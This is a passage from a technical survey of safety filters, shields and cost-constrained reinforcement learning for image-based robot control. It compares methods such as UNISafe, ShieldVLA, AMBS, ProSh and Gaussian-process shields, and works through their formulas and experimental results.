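
In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) define hallucinations as predictions that look plausible but depart from reality, and argue that missing data is the main cause. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on videos of 200 simulated tasks. When shown an unfamiliar maze, the model sometimes reconstructed it with the walls of a maze from its training data. In other cases it ignored the action, so a filter would get nearly the same prediction for braking as for coasting. It also predicted impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

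Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that need no labels. The first turns a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image and measures how much the latent state has changed. The second repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. The third measures how much the prediction shifts during the steps that generate it. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a correlation of about 0.8 with the prediction error. All the tasks were simulated, and they did not test whether the signals prevent accidents.

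### UNISafe: treating disagreement as failure

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, extends the latent safety filter of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy with an ensemble of networks, ten for the car and five for the robot arm. Each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next latent state from the current latent state and the action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Their predictions should be similar where the recordings contain many examples, but can differ elsewhere.

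A wide spread may also mean that the outcome is truly random, which is different from a lack of data. UNISafe therefore uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the formula becomes

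u = ln( 2 / (1 + e^(−d²/(4σ²))) )

If the two networks predict the same mean, u is zero for any σ. If their means are 2 apart, u is 0.38 for σ = 1 but only 0.05 for σ = 3, because the same difference matters less when both networks predict a wide range of outcomes. A simpler measure, the variance of the means, would be the same in both cases.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold ε for u. In the block task described below, Seo and colleagues held back 100 recordings from training. For each one, they found the level of disagreement that 5% of its steps exceed, then used the 96th smallest of these levels as ε. For a new recording of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that disagreement exceeds ε in no more than 5% of the steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

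The filter then uses a new margin,

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) }, where κ is a positive constant.

The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε. Suppose ε = 0.3, κ = 1, and the networks disagree by 0.7 about what happens when the car enters the rectangle. The margin after that step is −0.4, even if the imagined scene looks safe. The state before it gets the value min{4, −0.4} = −0.4, so the filter stops the car from continuing. Reachability passes the low value to earlier states, and the backup policy learns to turn away while the car can still avoid the rectangle.

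If even the backup action leads to disagreement above ε, the robot halts and asks for human help. This suits a robot arm, but not a car that is moving too fast to stop in time.

### Results with a car, stacked blocks and Jenga

In one car test, the recordings consisted of 1,000 careful drives around an obstacle and 50 random ones. UNISafe accepted 5% of the truly unsafe states, compared with 30% for the same filter without the disagreement term. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car facing the obstacle, UNISafe's backup policy stayed safe in 82% of runs, compared with 63% for the filter without the term. Across all of the roughly 10,000 recoverable starting positions, the two policies were almost equally safe (97% and 98%, respectively).

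UNISafe's advantage over the plain filter was also larger when the recordings covered less. With no random drives in the recordings, UNISafe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84, while the plain filter had 0.50, no better than guessing. With 500 random drives, both reached 0.97.

In the simulated block task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

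| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Plain latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe, with the variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe replaced 38% of the task policy's actions, while the plain filter replaced 7%. The version that used the variance of the means had slightly fewer failures, but it left the task unfinished much more often because it also avoided transitions that were merely random. When the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 52% without a filter, 49% with the plain filter and 22% with UNISafe.

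The hardware test used Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. The 720 training recordings included 90 collapses, which covered only some of the ways a tower can fall. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. It fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the plain filter, even though the plain filter had a stricter threshold. These replays contained only harmful sequences, so they do not measure how often UNISafe obstructs good play. In a separate demonstration, a person steering the arm with UNISafe running could still tilt and extract blocks.

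### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement is a reliable warning only if the networks disagree wherever they are wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased Dreams* for the RSSM, the type of world model that UNISafe uses. On four simulated control tasks, they started 50-step predictions from unfamiliar states. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted towards situations that were common in training, where the networks agree.

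UNISafe can tolerate this drift if the networks disagree at the moment of the jump. Its safety value is the minimum over all steps, so later agreement cannot cancel an earlier alarm. But if no step raises an alarm, UNISafe has no protection against the error.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a car at normal speed, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's networks had all learned the normal speed, so they made similar wrong predictions, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The adaptive filter ACoFi also failed, because its critic had learned from the same world model and its two estimates remained consistent for several steps after the car entered the zone.

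### Comparing each prediction with the next image

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly. After each step, the encoder computes the latent state zₜ from the new image, and the filter compares it with the earlier prediction ẑₜ:

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

The filter uses these errors to set a radius q, with the same kind of updating rule as ACoFi, so q grows after an error larger than the current radius. To check the next action, the filter takes the lowest safety value among all latent states within q of the predicted one. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.6, and the value falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.45, so the action passes a threshold of 0.15. With a radius of 2, the lowest value is 0, so the backup policy takes over.

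The radius has an upper limit, set from calibration recordings, because a very large radius would include latent states that match no real situation. The filter starts at this limit because it has not yet observed any errors.

A theorem bounds the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, this share is at most 30% plus 17/T over T steps, with 95% probability. For 100 steps, the bound is 47%. The theorem assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and it does not bound how often accidents happen.

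In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal then had a simulated arm place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to that of the other methods. When they delayed the images or changed the model's time step, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures under these changes, but it often stalled.

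The researchers replayed recorded throws, both good and bad, 480 times in total on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they added a sudden jerk, their filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures, while ACoFi and the plain filter prevented few. When the images arrived ten frames (two thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as theirs. Their filter took about 40 ms per decision, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others, but was still fast enough to make 15 decisions per second.

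This method can react only to errors that have already occurred. If the car approaches the purple rectangle over ordinary ground, every prediction is accurate until the car enters, so the radius stays small and gives no warning. UNISafe can detect that hazard in advance, provided its networks make different predictions there. The two methods therefore detect different errors, and a robot could use both.

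### Unfamiliar but safe

UNISafe treats every unfamiliar situation as a failure, although many are harmless. In one of Seo and colleagues' experiments, a car that avoids the obstacle may leave the area covered by the recordings, which is safe but unfamiliar. They therefore had to use the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside that area. A robot with only a camera would not have this information.

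A filter that avoids everything unfamiliar also prevents the robot from collecting the data that would make it familiar. Hansen and Wang instead use a warning signal as a reward for exploration. They collected 50 episodes for each of ten new tasks by choosing actions for which the signal predicted hallucination. Retraining on these episodes raised the average task score from 0.28 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from human players or expert policies gave 0.36, and data from random actions gave 0.23. The exploration took place in simulators, where a crash does no harm.

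Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise called Dyna-SAuR, which expands the familiar region gradually:

1. An ensemble learns the dynamics from an initial set of recordings.
2. A safety filter trains inside this model. It earns a reward for each step that is both safe and familiar, and a large penalty for leaving that region. A further penalty discourages it from blocking more actions than necessary.
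3. A task policy trains with the filter in place and collects new data in the real environment.
4. The ensemble learns from the new data, which enlarges the familiar region, and the cycle starts again.

Dyna-SAuR observes exact states rather than images. The state has four numbers for a cart that balances a pole and 17 for a two-legged walker. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods. The cart's goal lay far outside the initial data, yet the agent learned to reach it with at most one failure per training run. On the walker, the familiar region grew less and reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider exploration in high-dimensional systems a limitation, and a latent state with hundreds of numbers would probably make exploration harder.

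### Shields that simulate ahead

A look-ahead shield such as AMBS has the same weakness. If the world model wrongly predicts that the car escapes every hazard missing from its training data, all 512 imagined futures look safe. The shield could count a future as unsafe if disagreement exceeds a threshold at any step. It should not use the average or final disagreement, because Berger and colleagues found that disagreement falls as predictions drift back to familiar situations.

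Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, apply a check at every step in a filter for agents with exact states. They calculate

certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

and require it to stay above a threshold throughout the planned actions. With a noise variance of 0.04, a disagreement variance of 0.01 gives a certainty of 0.8, and one of 0.16 gives 0.2. The plan also has to end in a region where a controller can keep the system safe. In tests of a simplified version, exploration was substantially safer than with earlier neural-network filters that ignored disagreement.

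Even a check at every step can miss a hazard that gradually disappears from the prediction. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam trained a classifier to detect obstacles from the latent states of an RSSM in a driving simulator. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.85 on latent states updated with images but only 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, the length of AMBS's simulations. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.52 as an indicator of obstacles, so it gave no warning of the lost obstacle information. The result comes from a single training run.

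Correcting a suspicious prediction could also hide a hazard. *MEND* (2026) describes a method that finds the suspicious parts of a predicted latent state and moves them towards valid ones. If the training data contain no crashes, this correction could turn a predicted crash into a safe scene. A shield would therefore do better to treat the suspicious prediction as a reason to refuse the action.

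## Certificates, shields and cost limits measured against one another

Few experiments compare methods from different families on the same task, and even fewer use camera images. No published experiment seems to compare a learned certificate with a shield built from a symbolic model on the same images. The closest experiments compare either a learned barrier or a look-ahead shield with a cost limit.

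### A barrier and a cost limit on the same camera tasks

Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA alongside SafeVLA, which trains under a cost limit, and VisionCBF, a learned barrier for camera-based control that they describe as a run-time filter on a fixed policy. The five simulated tasks were steering a car seen from above, driving a wheeled robot through a cluttered room, finding objects in a house, fetching them, and reaching past a cylinder with a robot arm. Each cell gives the average cost per episode, then the success rate over 200 episodes. An episode succeeds only if the robot reaches its goal without a violation.

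| Method | Car | Wheeled robot | Finding | Fetching | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 45.7 / 8% | 22.2 / 30% | 13.2 / 45% | 14.1 / 15% | 45.0 / 10% |
| SafeVLA (cost limit) | 2.66 / 22% | 14.6 / 34% | 1.82 / 59% | 8.98 / 34% | 13.4 / 34% |
| VisionCBF (barrier) | 1.31 / 18% | 12.1 / 38% | 1.22 / 24% | 6.34 / 18% | 6.8 / 29% |
| ShieldVLA | 1.3 / 32% | 6.9 / 54% | 1.44 / 68% | 5.5 / 49% | 3.5 / 45% |

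The barrier had a lower cost than the cost-limit method on all five tasks but a lower success rate on four. On the finding task, it succeeded less often than the policy with no safety training. Its cost there was the lowest of all, so the robot probably failed mostly by not reaching the object.

ShieldVLA trains with a reachability critic, which determines whether each update aims to improve reward or safety. To separate the critic's effect from that of this gating, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but used it as an ordinary penalty with a multiplier. On the wheeled robot, this version had a cost of 7.8 and a success rate of 33%. Most of ShieldVLA's reduction in cost relative to SafeVLA therefore comes from the critic and its labels, while the higher success rate comes from the gating.

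The main evidence comparing shields with cost limits on the same images comes from Goodall and Belardinelli, who tested their look-ahead shields, AMBS and RECREG, against DreamerV3-Lag, which uses a cost limit. AMBS had fewer violations but lower reward than DreamerV3-Lag in Safety Gym, and RECREG earned more reward than DreamerV3-Lag on Seaquest.

### Three ways to correct an action

Studies designed to compare families of methods mostly give the agent a short list of exact numbers as input. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark of this kind, compares three ways to enforce the same safe set: replacing an unsafe action with a randomly sampled safe one, projecting it onto the nearest safe action, and masking unsafe actions so that the agent can choose only safe ones. The tasks are to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a drone that moves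 in a vertical plane and whose state consists of six numbers.

Replacement, projection and masking each prevented every violation with five learning algorithms and ten runs each. The unprotected agents still had violations after training converged. On the drone, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it intervened less often. Penalizing each correction raised reward further and made corrections rarer. These results depend on a safe set computed from known equations of motion, and converting that set into a usable form takes too much computation for systems with many state variables.

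Projection can make learning harder because it can map different unsafe actions to the same safe one. Suppose a filter requires the car from the earlier examples to brake at 2.9 m/s² or more. Whether the policy proposes 0, 1 or 2 m/s², the car brakes at 2.9 and the reward is the same. The agent therefore cannot learn from the reward that 2 is closer to an acceptable action than 0. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared correction from the reward. With a weight of 1, the penalties for the three proposals are 8.4, 3.6 and 0.8, so training pushes the policy to brake harder.

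Markgraf and colleagues also asked whether the projection should be part of the environment or the policy during training. If it is part of the environment, the agent learns its effects by experience, whereas building it into the policy lets training calculate how each proposal changes the corrected action. Building it in provides more information in principle, but when several proposals lead to the same corrected action, the calculated effect is zero and the policy gets no signal.

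Experiments compared the two designs on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system. For A2C, an algorithm that samples its actions at random, the two designs are mathematically equivalent. For TD3, which always proposes the same action in a given state, placing the projection in the environment worked better on every task except the pendulum. With an added penalty, the built-in version matched or outperformed the other but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. An engineer who adds a filter to an existing learning algorithm therefore loses little by leaving the algorithm unchanged and penalising corrections.

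### A shield that enforces a cost budget

A shield can also enforce the same kind of requirement as a constrained policy. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, give the agent a budget for expected future cost and train a critic to estimate the lowest cost that remains achievable after each action. The policy proposes a probability for each action together with a share of the budget. If the proposal exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the backup action just often enough to bring the average down. Ignoring discounting, with a budget of 10, a proposal that needs 16 and a backup action that needs 4, the required probability of the backup action is

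(16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 0.5

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give an example in which a risky action has a reward and a cost of 1, a safe action has a reward and a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0.5. The best permitted policy chooses each action half the time. A classical shield would always block the risky action, but their shield still allows it half the time, which is the right behaviour if the designer cares about average cost.

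If the critic's estimates are never wrong by more than Δ, the expected discounted cost is at most

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a critic error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound, twice the limit of 10 that the paper uses on several tasks. The formal guarantee is therefore weak unless the critic is extremely accurate.

The measured costs were much lower than this bound suggests. On six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three runs each, ProSh kept its average cost within the limit almost throughout training. TD3-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS exceeded the limit on most tasks. PPO-Sauté, which includes the remaining budget in the policy's input, was the most consistently safe of the other methods. It achieved the highest reward on the hopping robot but almost none on the two goal-reaching tasks. ProSh's safety advantage came with lower reward on PointGoal than CPO and FOCOPS achieved. On CarGoal, ProSh's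 average cost was within the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with the constrained methods CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian in small environments with exact states. The constrained methods met the required safety level less reliably, and often earned less reward when they did meet it. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG with ProbShield, another shield with a formal limit on the risk of a whole run, and gave both shields the exact transition probabilities. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. ProbShield lets the agent divide the remaining risk among possible next states, which permits better policies in theory but gives the learning algorithm a much larger set of choices to search.

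### A policy that stays unsafe without its shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield for systems whose equations of motion are unknown. The shield predicts motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows where data are scarce. To check an action, it predicts the action's effect and then up to 100 steps under a simple backup controller. Around each predicted state, it calculates a region that should contain the true state. The shield allows the action if every region is safe and the last one lies where the backup controller is known to keep the system safe indefinitely.

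Calculating these regions directly avoids the tens of thousands of simulated futures that a sampling shield needs to confirm a very small risk.

The table shows four of the ten tasks, with the average return followed by the probability of staying safe at the end of training. DMPS is a shield that receives the exact equations of motion.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
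|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 / 100% | 65.1 / 100% | 152 / 98% | 171 / 81% |
| Steering around an obstacle | 22.9 / 100% | 20.2 / 100% | 15.3 / 94% | 34.2 / 0% |
| Driving under a speed limit | 23.0 / 100% | 22.8 / 100% | 22.9 / 97% | 22.9 / 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 / 100% | 1,000 / 100% | 1,005 / 98% | 624 / 0% |

Both constrained methods had a cost limit of 0.01, so a policy that met it would rarely have been unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian's zeros therefore mean that training never reached the limit, and they are little evidence of what a cost limit can achieve when training succeeds. The methods also started with different information about the system. The constrained methods had none, the Gaussian-process shield had a backup controller and a region where that controller works, and DMPS had the exact dynamics and ran without the random disturbances.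 Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that neither comparison is fair.

The perfect scores also need some qualification. The Gaussian-process shield allowed violations early in training, before its model was accurate. On the hopping robot, it intervened at every step, so the backup controller alone earned the return of 1,000, which is the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli also ran the learned policy without its shield to track its progress. At the end of training, the policy was still unsafe on its own, while the shielded system had no violations, so the policy worked well only with the shield.

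The shield therefore has to run whenever the robot does during deployment. An engineer cannot use it to make training safe and then remove it to save computing time. If the shield crashes or takes too long to respond, the robot should switch to the backup controller, because an unchecked action would come from the unsafe policy. Tests should also cover the policy with the shield switched off, since the combined system can have a low violation count even when the shield often prevents accidents.

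Training can reduce this dependence. RECREG assigns zero value to every action the shield rejects. Rewards in its theory are never negative, so a rejected action is never valued above an allowed one. This approach is only as reliable as the shield's decisions about which actions to reject, so the shield is still needed.

### The image studies side by side

The table brings together image experiments from all three families. The last column shows whether any component checks the policy's actions at run time.

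| Study | Task and observation | Training | Compared with | Violations | Reward or success | Run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Six Safety Gym tasks, front camera | 1–2 million steps | Cost limits | Lowest final cost on most tasks | Usually similar or higher | No |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Real arm lifting an open bag, cameras | Recorded trajectories | Switching filter | No spills in 60 trials with either filter | 80% against 38% | Yes |
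| Hunt and colleagues | Four simulated tasks, whole images | At least four runs per task | PPO, no safety mechanism | 0 in training, against 3,733–13,983 | Similar, higher on one task | Yes |
| Goodall and Belardinelli (AMBS) | PointGoal1, robot's camera | 1 million steps | Cost limit | 9,354 in training, against 24,996 | 17.3 against 19.2 | Yes |
| As and colleagues | PointGoal1, front camera | 1 million steps | Cost limits, using lidar | About 34,000 in training | 18.8 | No |
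| Huang and colleagues | Five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, front and rear cameras | 2 million steps | Cost limit | 94% lower cost | About the same | No |
| Tomilin and colleagues | Eight robot tasks, one camera | 500 million steps | PPO and cost limits | Limit harder to meet than with numerical input | No useful policy on five tasks | No |
| Tayal and Nambi | Five navigation and arm tasks, colour images | Equal for all methods | Cost limit and barrier | 57% lower cost than SafeVLA | Success 13 points higher than SafeVLA | No |

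Averaging these rows by family would be a mistake because the studies measure violations differently. A violation is a step inside a harmless painted circle in one study and a spilled bag in another. Some studies count violations throughout training, others only at the end. Simulators label violations exactly, while people label spills by eye.

The cost limits also differ. Huang and colleagues allowed 2 violations per episode, while As and colleagues allowed 25, so their agents were solving different problems. Zhan and colleagues set no limit and penalised every predicted violation. Tomilin and colleagues showed with their CRAX benchmark that tuning can matter as much as the choice of method.

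Even the two PointGoal1 rows are hard to compare. The AMBS agent, which uses a shield, had about 25,000 fewer training violations than As and colleagues' agent, which uses a cost limit. DreamerV3-Lag also uses a cost limit, and it had about 9,000 fewer violations than As and colleagues' agent. More than a third of the gap therefore lies between two cost-limit methods, so the full gap may overstate how much safer shields are. The newer world model could explain some of the gap.

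### Knowledge, training violations and computing time

Cost limits need the least preparation. The designer supplies a cost signal and a limit, and the agent learns to stay within it. A learned certificate needs images labelled as safe or failed, and usually recordings that include failures. A classical shield needs a model of everything relevant to safety, plus a vision system that identifies the model's current state from images.

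However, a shield can learn its model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the agent gathers experience. In most of its test environments, the adaptive shield had about as many violations as a shield with the true model. The first update usually changed the allowed actions so much that the agent in effect faced a new environment, and reward recovered only as the policy adapted. The method removes the need for a hand-written model, but it still requires reliable perception because the shield must be able to recognise the state.

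This preparation largely determines how much an agent must learn about hazards through its own failures. Hunt and colleagues avoided all safety violations during training because their engineers had supplied knowledge of the hazards in advance. The bag-lifting filters relied on recordings of earlier spills, whereas constrained agents learn from failures during training. In a simulator, those failures use up only computing time, so cost limits are most attractive where the simulator is accurate enough for the policy to transfer.

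At run time, a constrained policy needs no extra computation. A classical shield can look up the allowed actions in a table once the vision system has identified the state. A learned critic can score actions within milliseconds, while a look-ahead shield has to simulate many futures first. Planners that surround their predictions with a safety margin were the slowest and were too slow for a fast vehicle.

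### Effects on the task

A run-time filter changes actions after the policy has chosen them, so the robot may reach situations the policy never learned to handle. LatentCBF's corrections sometimes stalled the bag-lifting arm in this way. The fine-tuned filters that Tabbara and colleagues tested on CarGoal also kept the robot from its goal in most episodes.

Training under a constraint lets the policy find another way to do the task. SafeVLA reduced violations without lowering its success rate on object finding. However, a penalty applied everywhere can make the policy overly cautious where there is no danger. Tayal and Nambi's gating avoids this, but it depends on a critic that can identify where danger begins. When they replaced the critic's graded labels with a plain collision signal, the arm's cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but its success rate fell from 45% to 25%.

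### When the camera is wrong

A classical shield loses its guarantee when it receives the wrong state, but engineers can inspect the reported state and measure how often it is wrong. With a learned certificate, the error may be in the encoder or the certificate, and both kinds of error are hard to spot in a vector of several hundred numbers.

One advantage of a constrained policy is that its training cost usually comes from the simulator, not from its own perception. A hazard that the camera often misses therefore still raises the measured cost and pushes the policy to be more careful in similar scenes. This correction stops when training ends, and no component then checks the policy's actions against a safety requirement in new conditions.

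Tayal and Nambi tested this by changing colours and lighting together. SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 on the wheeled robot and from 1.82 to 3.27 on object finding. ShieldVLA's cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 on the wheeled robot but fell from 1.44 to 0.77 on object finding. ShieldVLA may have learned to keep a greater distance from hazards. Tayal and Nambi suggest instead that the critic's estimates become more cautious on unfamiliar images and trigger recovery earlier, but this cannot explain the result because the critic is used only in training.

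### Combining the families

Because these methods fail in different ways, a robot can benefit from using more than one. A policy trained under a cost limit rarely proposes dangerous actions, and a run-time filter handles the rest. Because the filter intervenes less often, the policy also stays in more familiar situations. The penalties for corrections in the studies by Krasowski and Markgraf work this way, as does the version of AMBS that adds a safety penalty to the task policy.

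Certificates and classical shields also suit different hazards. For a robot arm working near people, an engineer can write a rule that the arm must stop at a certain distance from a person, and a shield can enforce it using measured positions. A certificate learned from labelled images could cover spills, which have no such formula. If both are used, the designer must check that there is always at least one action that both accept. For example, stopping abruptly may satisfy the distance rule but spill an open cup.

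How much a safety filter helps depends on how independent its errors are from the policy's. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action in 1% of steps, and the filter misses 2% of dangerous actions. If the misses are unrelated to the policy's mistakes, a dangerous action gets through in 0.02% of steps. If the policy and the filter share an encoder whose output omits the hazard, the filter may miss every dangerous action that the policy proposes for that reason, and the rate could be as high as 1%. A second safety mechanism is therefore most useful with its own encoder, and preferably with a different sensor.
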